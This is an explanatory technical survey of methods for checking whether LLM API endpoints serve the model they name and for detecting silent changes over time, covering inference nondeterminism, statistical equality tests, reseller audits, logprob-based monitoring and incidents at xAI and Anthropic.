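Exact probabilities are rare on real servers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains how the other requests in a batch can change a model's probabilities. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order a chip uses for a model's arithmetic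 depends partly on how many requests it is processing at once. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. The server would repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the variation looks random to a single customer.

Horace He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely token. The completions included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the arithmetic programs were replaced with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement raised the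 time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines (programs that run a model and serve its answers), now have modes intended to remove this variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether these modes give exactly the same logits when the batch changes, when the engine processes a prompt in different-sized pieces, or when it reuses stored work. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations of the two engines failed some comparisons of every kind. Qin and colleagues also built an engine that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than the other engines' default modes.

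Testers should expect noise, because operators rarely turn on deterministic inference for customers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes it as largely confined to debugging and verification. Even a fully deterministic engine may give different results on another type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

### Averaging out the noise

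Noise makes two models look further apart than they are. If two endpoints have identical distributions but each returned probability is slightly off, the measured $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ will differ. The score ignores the sign of the difference, so these errors can't cancel when the tester averages over answers.

The effect can be large. Suppose a tester compares an endpoint with itself on 500-token answers, reads each token's probability once per side, and every reading has an independent random error of about 1.9%. Over 500 tokens, these errors typically change the ratio between the two estimated probabilities of an answer by a factor of about 1.8, and the estimated TV is about 0.23 instead of 0. Averaging 16 readings of each token's probability lowers the estimate to about 0.06.

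Repeated readings also show whether a small difference is real. Price and colleagues compared several implementations of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. With single readings, two pairs of implementations seemed to differ by nearly the same amount. With more readings, the estimate for one pair kept falling, as did the estimate for an implementation compared with itself. That pair turned out to be the same program under different names. The estimate for the other pair settled at a positive value, indicating a real difference.

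A multilevel scheme reduces the total number of readings by taking many readings for only a few answers. The tester first scores many answers roughly, with few readings for each token, and averages the scores. For a smaller set of answers, the tester computes two scores, one from few readings and one from about twice as many. The average difference between the two scores estimates the error in the rough scores and serves as a correction. Each further level doubles the readings again and uses about half as many answers. The first average plus all the corrections has the same expected value as if every answer had received the largest number of readings. The corrections need few answers because two scores for the same answer are usually close.

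In theory, the number of queries the scheme needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$, apart from logarithmic factors. The practical savings were smaller. On 2,000-token answers from two real engines, it needed up to 4.4 times fewer queries than a fixed number of readings chosen from the same pilot data, but only about 1.3 times fewer than the best fixed number chosen in hindsight. It saved nothing when the engines had almost no noise, so a tester who finds little noise in a pilot run can use a fixed number of readings instead.

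### Two engines serving identical weights

Price and colleagues applied the method to vLLM and SGLang, serving the same weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Each engine generated 512 answers of exactly 500 tokens to the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint." Both sampled from the 20 most likely tokens at temperature 1. The estimated TV was 0.586, so a tester who knew both distributions could identify the engine from a single story with about 79% accuracy.

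To score an answer, the researchers forced each engine to write it token by token and recorded the probabilities the engine computed. The engines also have a built-in function that scores a whole text at once, but it does the arithmetic differently. For 37% of SGLang's own answers, the function gave zero probability to at least one token that SGLang had written. Using this function would have changed the estimate to 0.550.

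Someone with only API access can't replay answers this way. The closest substitute is to send each prefix as a new request, but this may have the same problem. Qin and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM's default mode and compared the logits computed while generating a text with those computed when the same text was given as input. The logits were the same at only 53 of 384 positions.

Noise explains almost none of the 0.586 distance. The replayed probabilities varied by only about 0.03% between readings, which would put an engine at a distance of about 0.004 from itself. The distance comes from small, consistent differences that build up over 500 tokens. When both engines allowed a token, their logprobs for it typically differed by about 0.05, which is a difference of about 5% in probability. If such differences are independent, they often make a whole story two or three times as likely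 on one engine as on the other.

About half of the estimate, 0.29, comes from stories containing a token that one engine excluded. A token ranked 20th on one engine may be 21st on the other, which then never produces it. Each of these stories gets a score of 1. The total therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, as new runs with different cutoffs showed:

| Tokens allowed at each step | TV | From excluded tokens | From other differences |
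|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The estimate was still falling at 100 tokens, so these runs don't show what the distance would be without a cutoff.

The result also depended on the batch size used for scoring. When the researchers rescored the same stories in batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of 512, they got 0.363 and 0.423, down from 0.586. Part of that drop comes from the cutoff, which was 100 tokens for the two new figures and 20 for 0.586. The 0.45 in the table is a closer comparison, although it comes from newly written stories, and it suggests that batching alone matters much less than the drop from 0.586 implies. The rescored stories still came from the original batches, so 0.363 and 0.423 aren't true TVs between engines running at those batch sizes.

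Longer answers are easier to tell apart, but this was difficult to measure. A second run with a declared length of 2,000 tokens gave 0.677 for the full answers. For the first 500 tokens, it gave 0.541, compared with 0.586 in the original run. SGLang reserves memory according to the declared length, so it had to use smaller batches, and the batches differed between writing and scoring. In over half of its 2,000-token answers, SGLang assigned zero probability to at least one token it had written itself, so part of the 0.677 is an artifact of the measurement.

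### How the distance varies with the prompt

Across six prompts, the distance between the two engines ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the robot story. This spread of 0.22 is smaller than the lowest of the six distances, although the paper's main text describes the variation as comparable to the distance itself. The worst-prompt distance must be at least 0.59, apart from estimation error, but six prompts are too few to tell how much larger it is.

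The variation probably arises because the model is more certain of its next token when it writes code. The tokens it chose had an average probability of 0.70 in the code and 0.54 in the story. For a token of probability $p$, the engines' logprobs typically differed by about $0.09(1-p)$ on both prompts.

The softmax formula predicts this pattern. If a token has probability $p$ and its logit rises by a small amount $\delta$ while the others stay the same, its logprob rises by about $(1-p)\delta$. A logit difference of about 0.09 would therefore produce the observed curve, with almost no effect on tokens with probability near 1. Likely tokens are also further from the cutoff, so the engines rarely differ on whether to allow them. Price and colleagues compared only the two extreme prompts in this way and call the explanation suggestive.

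*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in the noise of single systems. The researchers ran four models 50 times per prompt on four types of chip, alongside other requests that varied. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The probabilities fluctuated noticeably when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all near 0 or 1. A tester looking for differences between two systems should therefore favor prompts where the next token is uncertain, but should expect more noise on them too.

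### Comparing an endpoint with itself

Identical weights don't guarantee a distance of zero, so a measured distance means little without a baseline. The tester can get one by comparing the reference endpoint with itself, using the same prompts, answer length and number of readings as in the main comparison. The distance between two sets of measurements taken close together is mostly noise. Measuring at different times of day also captures how the endpoint's behavior changes with its load. This is a real change in the distribution, so more readings won't remove it.

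*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether vLLM's answers change when it reuses cached work from earlier requests. Turning the cache on changed 62.5% of test episodes in one configuration and 53.8% in another. Repeating a run with the cache on changed only 8.8% of episodes at 16-bit precision, and runs with the cache off repeated exactly.

The same check works for a whole group of providers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compared providers serving the same named model by a statistic called energy distance, which is larger when outputs differ more between two batches than within each batch. Every provider was closer to itself than to any other provider, which is necessary for the distances to identify providers.

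Subtracting the baseline from the measured distance would overcorrect. In the earlier example, noise alone produced an apparent distance of 0.23. If the true distance were 0.39, the same noise would raise the estimate only to about 0.42, because random errors partly cancel against real differences within each answer. Taking more readings until the estimate stops falling is better.

A large distance between two endpoints with the same weights may also come from different default settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on several engines and found benchmark scores up to 16.6 points apart. The largest gaps came mostly from hidden defaults. The engine Ollama added an extra start token to prompts and penalized repeated words by default. Turning off the penalty raised one model's score on a set of math problems by 11.67 points. Testers who control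 both engines should match such settings first, since the remaining numerical differences are much harder to remove.

A published distance should come with the prompt, the answer length, the temperature, the token cutoff and the batch conditions, along with the self-comparison. For engines the tester runs, Pape and colleagues also recommend reporting the software version, numerical precision and hardware. For a commercial API, they recommend reporting the provider, the exact model name, the date and any version identifier the API returns. If a router such as OpenRouter chooses among providers, the tester should record which provider answered each request, because a change of provider could look like a change in the model.

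## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

To test whether an endpoint serves the model it names, a customer only needs to detect a difference from that model, not measure the total variation distance (TV). Customers have reason to test, because a provider can save money on every request by secretly substituting a smaller or quantized model while still charging the advertised price.

The tester first needs a reference to compare the API with. If the developer has published the weights, the tester can run them. Otherwise, the reference has to be a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API. The tester then fixes the prompts, the answer length and settings such as temperature, and makes sure that both sides process exactly the same text. The text can differ because chat software wraps every prompt in a template, and templates vary. Gao and colleagues compared their token counts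 with those the APIs reported, and found that the default Llama 3.1 template inserts the current date, while the APIs apparently left it out.

The tester then collects answers from the API and the reference model, preferably within a day or so of each other, computes a statistic for how much they differ, and gets a p-value from a permutation test. A tester with plenty of reference answers can instead draw pairs of batches from the reference alone and count how often they differ by at least as much as the API batch differed from the reference batch.

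### Comparing answers token by token

Model Equality Testing uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the reference $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from the endpoint $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z).$$

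(Many textbooks call this quantity the squared MMD.) When the two distributions are the same, answers from different sides resemble each other as much as answers from the same side, and the terms cancel. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

The test pads short answers to the full length $L$. It compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results over prompts.

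Suppose a prompt asks for an adjective and an animal, and each word is one token. The reference answers "red fox", "red fox" and "red hen", and the endpoint answers "red hen", "grey hen" and "grey hen". Within each batch, the three pairs match at two, one and one positions, an average of 4/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each batch have six matches, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. There are ten ways to split the six answers into two groups of three, and two of them give a value that high, so the p-value is 0.2. With only three answers per side, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

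With this kernel, the MMD equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' token frequencies at each position:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\bigl(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\bigr)^2.$$

The test can therefore detect a difference between batches of long answers even if no two answers are identical. However, it ignores how tokens combine. If one model outputs "red fox" half the time and "grey hen" half the time, while another outputs all four combinations equally often, both have the same token frequencies at every position, so the MMD is zero even though the TV is 0.5. A kernel that counts only exact matches can detect this difference, but it needs answers to repeat. In one comparison with 50-token answers, the exact-match test detected 4-bit quantization 5% of the time and the Hamming test 93%.

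### What the test detected in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked five Llama and Mistral models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, collecting an average of ten answers per snippet at temperature 1. They compared each original with copies at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision and with a watermarked copy. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own model's text. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test's median power to detect these changes was 77.4%.

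Results varied widely around that median. The test detected 8-bit quantization every time on Llama 3 70B but only 8% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, barely more often than it raised false alarms. It was also weak at detecting the 16-bit copies, although most customers would accept that precision.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, was easier to detect. After 42 training steps on 1,000 examples, the test had more than 50% power to detect the altered Llama 3 8B, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

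Replacing the whole model was even easier to detect. The researchers tested five of their models against a pool of 13, and the test caught every swap between families. Within the Llama family, its power ranged from 53% to 100%. Estimated MMDs among the 13 models mostly grouped them by family rather than size.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers used the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven did: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, though the researchers did not share the results with it before publication.

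A flagged endpoint may be no worse than the reference weights. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B solved 19% of a set of coding problems, compared with 17% for the reference weights, while Perplexity's solved none. Customers can use the test to decide which endpoints to check, but someone still has to read the answers to judge their quality.

### One answer per prompt

If a tester sends the same prompts repeatedly, a dishonest provider could spot them and answer with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real users' conversations. The test needs the reference model's weights, so it works for Llama but not for GPT or Claude.

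For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one answer from the API and 100 from the reference model. The tester then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank each token in every answer against the model's whole vocabulary, with rank 1 for the most likely next token at that position. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores about 0.52, and one made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.

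The tester then finds the share of the 100 reference answers that score below the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If the API serves the reference model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute that picks unlikely tokens more often will produce too many shares near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the 100 shares are from an even spread and gives the p-value.

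Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that the provider sent to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. For 4-bit quantization, the rank test scored 0.39 on Gemma, 0.59 on Mistral and 0.64 on Llama, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for the MMD test. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization, and on Gemma and Mistral both scored below 0.1, close to the false-positive rate. Both tests did well at detecting hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety behavior, with the rank test scoring between 0.86 and 0.89.

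The rank test also scored higher than the MMD test on every fine-tuned model. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data, or about 16 training steps. This figure can't be compared directly with the 42-step result from 2024, because the two studies used different training methods and learning rates that differed by a factor of 100.

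On real providers, the two tests agreed except on a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, where the MMD test rejected equality every time and the rank test did so 19% of the time. The endpoint was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. They also compared identical Llama weights on two types of chip, and the MMD test rejected equality 14% of the time at a nominal 5% significance level. The baseline comparison of the reference with itself should therefore include different hardware.

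### Resellers of closed models

For closed models, the reference has to be the developer's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this approach on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that get around developers' regional restrictions. They traced 17 such services through the code of 187 research papers, then tested eight models at three of the services.

Model Equality Testing at the 5% level rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. If every endpoint had served the model it named, chance would have produced about three rejections. A rejection doesn't show what the endpoint is serving instead. A separate fingerprint test does pick the most likely model from a known list, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed it.

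Zhang and colleagues also set up six endpoints whose models they knew. The equality test raised false alarms on 4.67% of honest trials and missed 18.67% of substitutions. It missed 18% even when GLM-4 9B, a small open model, replaced GPT-5. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test had caught every swap between model families. A tester therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured in one set-up will hold in another.

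### Asking for a choice from a short list

Relays are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing them with prompts that ask for a very short answer, chosen from a list of letters, numbers or colors. Models have strong preferences even when asked to choose at random, and these preferences differ between models.

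The test uses five prompts, three in English and two in Chinese. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each from the reference endpoint and stores the counts. An audit then needs only 50 answers per prompt from the relay, or 250 in total. Answers that don't fit the list go into a category of their own. For each prompt, Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares the observed counts with those expected if both endpoints had the same preferences:

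$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

If 600 of the reference's 1,000 answers are the number 7, and 20 of the relay's 50 answers are, the pooled rate is 59%, so the expected count of 7s for the relay is about 29.5. Summing the terms for 7 and for all other numbers combined, on both endpoints, gives a statistic of 7.9 and a p-value of about 0.005.

The Cauchy combination test merges the p-values from the five prompts:

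$$T=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T.$$

The tangent turns a p-value near 0 into a very large number and a p-value of 0.5 into 0, so one revealing prompt can determine the result. If one prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005. The approximation still works when the p-values are somewhat dependent, which can happen when requests share a server.

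A prompt's p-value is exactly 1 when both endpoints always give the same single answer. The corresponding tangent is minus infinity, which would cancel the evidence from every other prompt. The published pseudocode sets a floor of 0.0001 for the p-values but no ceiling, so the safest implementation drops these prompts.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 possible swaps among 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with 1,000 audits of each swap. When the endpoint served the right model, the mean p-value was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. For most swaps, the mean p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001, and for the hardest to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, it was about 0.005. On four models they examined more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference answers cost at most $0.96.

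The 99.5% average includes 15 swaps for every honest endpoint, so a 5% false-positive rate would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points. The swaps also used only different models, not quantized copies of the same one, which are harder to detect and accounted for much of the missing statistical power in 2024.

The test can also fail when only the settings change. The researchers tried 26 configuration changes without changing the model, such as adding a neutral system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) or requiring answers in the JSON data format. Under the mildest changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but the other three models often failed. Moderate changes made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of its audits. A relay that adds one harmless sentence to every request could therefore fail even if it serves the model it names.

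### Choosing prompts, sample sizes and temperature

The best prompts are hard to guess. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, the power to detect 8-bit quantization was 11% with English Wikipedia snippets and 100% with Spanish or French ones. A mixture of five languages gave 79%, but a mixture of Wikipedia and chat prompts gave only 10%. Creative prompts generally did no worse than tightly constrained ones. A tester who has the weights can compare candidate sets of prompts in advance by quantizing or fine-tuning a copy of the model and measuring each set's power. A tester can also choose prompts by looking at the suspect endpoint's answers, but the test then needs new answers, because reusing the same ones would inflate the false-positive rate.

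More answers can make up for weak prompts. On Llama 3 8B, raising the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 increased the Hamming test's power to detect 8-bit quantization from 30% to 96%. This test compares answers character by character. Adding prompts at ten answers each also helped. Extra answers from the reference model alone helped only slightly, so most of the query budget has to go to the API. The best balance between prompts and answers per prompt depends on the test. The rank test needs many prompts with one API answer each, while the short-list test needs enough answers per prompt to estimate how often the model gives each answer.

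The reference and the tested model have to run at the same temperature. When the reference ran at temperature 1 and the tested model at 0.5 or 1.5, the Hamming test rejected equality at least 97% of the time. Some newer APIs don't let customers set the temperature. For those, the reference answers should come from an endpoint with the same default temperature.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why the simpler test of checking for identical answers at temperature 0 fails. Servers running the named model also give varying answers at temperature 0, because of the numerical noise described earlier. Even without noise, the test would cover only each model's most likely tokens and miss changes in the rest of the distribution.

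### When only some requests go to the substitute

Cai and colleagues also found that the MMD test lost power against quantized versions of small models, and when the provider substituted another model at random on only a fraction of requests, such as 20%.

Substitution is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If a share $\pi$ of requests goes to a substitute with distribution $S$, the endpoint's distribution is $(1-\pi)P+\pi S$, which differs from $P$ by $\pi(S-P)$. The TV is then $\pi$ times its value under full substitution, and the MMD, which squares the differences, is $\pi^2$ times its own. If 20% of requests go to the substitute, the MMD is 4% of its value under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same power.

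If the tester has stored reference counts for the likely substitutes, they can also estimate $\pi$, the share of requests sent to the substitute. Miao and colleagues search for the substitute and the value of $\pi$ that make the observed answers most probable. In simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error in $\pi$ was 0.061 with 50 answers per prompt and 0.030 with 200. They assume that the provider chooses at random which requests to send to the substitute. If a relay recognizes fifty identical requests for a random letter, it can send all of them to the genuine model, and the estimate will be close to zero regardless of what ordinary customers receive.

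### Testing many endpoints

A tester who checks 31 faithful endpoints at a 5% false-positive rate has an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0016, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Gao and colleagues used the correction to combine the three sets of prompts they tried on each of the smaller models, starting from a stricter threshold of 1%. They did not correct for the number of endpoints, but they flagged an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected equality.

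When a few false alarms are tolerable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure loses less power. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times $0.05/m$, and flags the endpoints with that p-value or a smaller one. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flags are false on average.

To meet a strict threshold, a test must be able to produce small enough p-values. A permutation test with 500 shuffles can't distinguish a p-value of 0.001 from one of 0.0001. The short-list test has a floor of 0.0001, and its combined p-value can't go below that either, so it could never flag anything under a Bonferroni correction for more than 500 endpoints. Repeated checks of the same endpoint also add to the number of tests.

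### Why a pass doesn't prove equality

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference and the endpoint each return "yes" in 25 of 50 samples. The p-value is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their rates runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points, so the TV on that prompt could still be close to 0.2. With 1,000 samples from each and the same even split, the interval narrows to about ±4 points. Both comparisons pass the test, but only the one with larger samples comes close to showing that the reference and the endpoint behave alike on this prompt.

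A tester who wants to support a claim of equality needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least some tolerance, say 5 percentage points, and the tester looks for enough evidence to reject it. The 1,000-answer comparison would provide that evidence, but the 50-answer one would be too small. This method works when the possible answers form a short list. For long answers, estimating TV takes so many samples that the published audits test only for a difference.

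Even an equivalence test covers only the prompts that the tester sent. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the equality test at all three shadow APIs when the prompts were competition mathematics problems, and the fingerprint test also identified it correctly each time. But its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% at those services, compared with 84% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers reference-free checks for shortened reasoning.

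How far a pass can be trusted also depends on how common substitution is. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on their own endpoints, if half of all endpoints were serving a substitute, about one in six of those that passed would be serving one. If only a tenth were, the figure would be about one in fifty, but a third of the endpoints that failed would be serving the model they name.

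Even a perfect test can miss rare substitution. If a provider randomly sends 1% of requests to another model whose answers the tester would always recognize, an audit of 250 requests has an 8% chance of including none of those requests. Finding no substitution in the audit would rule out only rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence, and only if the provider treats the tester's requests like everyone else's. Stronger assurance has to come from the provider, for example through cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer.

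## Detecting silent fine-tuning and other changes over time

An endpoint that passes an audit today may behave differently next week. Companies sometimes change a model, or the software around it, without telling users, and sometimes without noticing the effects.

Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, had three such incidents in 2025. In February it briefly censored certain sources, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. On May 14, somebody altered Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said this change was also unauthorized and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

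In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which left it susceptible to extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. In its apology, which appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the update was "independent of the underlying language model". The company then experimented with Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces those lines, which include an instruction for Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

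Anthropic's problems in the same year were accidental. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. From August 5, the company's routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

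Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing on September 4, a month after the error began.

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and a new instruction to give shorter answers. Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting, but its tests did not catch the bug or the harm from the new instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic published its explanation, several customers said they had canceled their subscriptions.

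The Claude Code changes did not affect Anthropic's API, and the Grok incidents of May and July involved the bot on X rather than the underlying model. Someone monitoring only the companies' model APIs would have seen nothing unusual. To catch such changes, a monitor has to query the product people use.

### Cheap enough to run every hour

A single audit can use thousands of tokens without costing much, but a monitor repeats the test thousands of times a year, which increases both the cost and the chance of a false alarm. One volunteer project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

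Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called logprob tracking. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the logprobs that the API returns for the most likely tokens. After collecting several responses from each of two periods, the tester averages each token's logprob within each period. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a'_i$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $m$ tokens appeared in total, the test statistic is

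$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar a'_i\right|.$$

Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 last week and have −0.6, −1.4 and −2.6 today. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so $S$ is 0.2. A permutation test then gives the p-value. If a token is missing from a response because the API returns only the top 5 or top 20, the tester fills in the lowest logprob in that response, which the true value cannot exceed.

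Detecting a small change takes far fewer queries with logprobs than with sampled tokens. Telling a token probability of 50% from 51% takes about 27,000 sampled tokens, but the same change raises the token's logprob by 0.02. If server noise typically moves a reading by 0.01, the averages of ten readings from each period would differ by more than four standard errors.

Almost any prompt works, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model and so shift its output even on unrelated text. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens. The longest improved the ROC AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest, so they kept "x" as the prompt.

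### Measuring sensitivity with TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues also built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find the smallest change that a method can detect. It turns one model into 58 versions, altered by increasing amounts. Some versions are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one example per step. The examples are real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what the models already produce, so training on them changes the models only subtly. Other versions lose a share of their weights, from about one in a thousand to all of them, or have random noise added to every weight.

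The researchers used TinyChange to make 290 altered versions of five open models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They processed the test prompts in batches with random prompts from other users, to imitate a busy server. They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a benchmark that checks for changes in accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test used ten answers per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered one.

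| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Question benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the question benchmark overlap, so results from these five models don't firmly establish which is more accurate overall. The difference in cost is clear. Logprob tracking was also much better at detecting small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one in a thousand of a model's weights had been removed, while the question benchmark reached that level only when one in 16 had been removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half had. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

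The yearly costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, collecting the twenty answers for one test takes twenty hours. Collecting twenty new answers every hour would cost twenty times as much, or about $2.80 a year for logprob tracking and $6,600 for the question benchmark.

### Why LoRA fine-tuning is harder to see

All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, using the same learning rate for both.

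| Training steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

LoRA took 256 steps to move the weights about as far as full fine-tuning did in one step. Distance between weights is only a rough guide to distance between outputs, but it is consistent with the detection results.

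Chauvin and colleagues attribute the gap to LoRA's low rank. LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which here limits the change to eight independent directions. If this change is roughly the best eight-direction approximation to the full update, it leaves out the rest of the update and is therefore smaller.

This can account for only a small part of the difference. A weight matrix in this model has at most 896 independent directions, and the eight largest must hold at least 8/896 of the update's squared length, so dropping the others can shorten the update by a factor of at most about 11. TinyChange also applies LoRA only to the attention layers, which shortens the total further. A larger cause is probably the convention of starting one of LoRA's two matrices at zero, which keeps their product tiny for many steps at a low learning rate. The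 ratio would then fall as training continues, as it does in the table. Developers commonly use higher learning rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so a real LoRA update may be easier to detect than the ones in TinyChange.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. After each request they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

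The rule had to be this strict because the monitoring added up to 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Even a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand would have produced about 37 false alarms.

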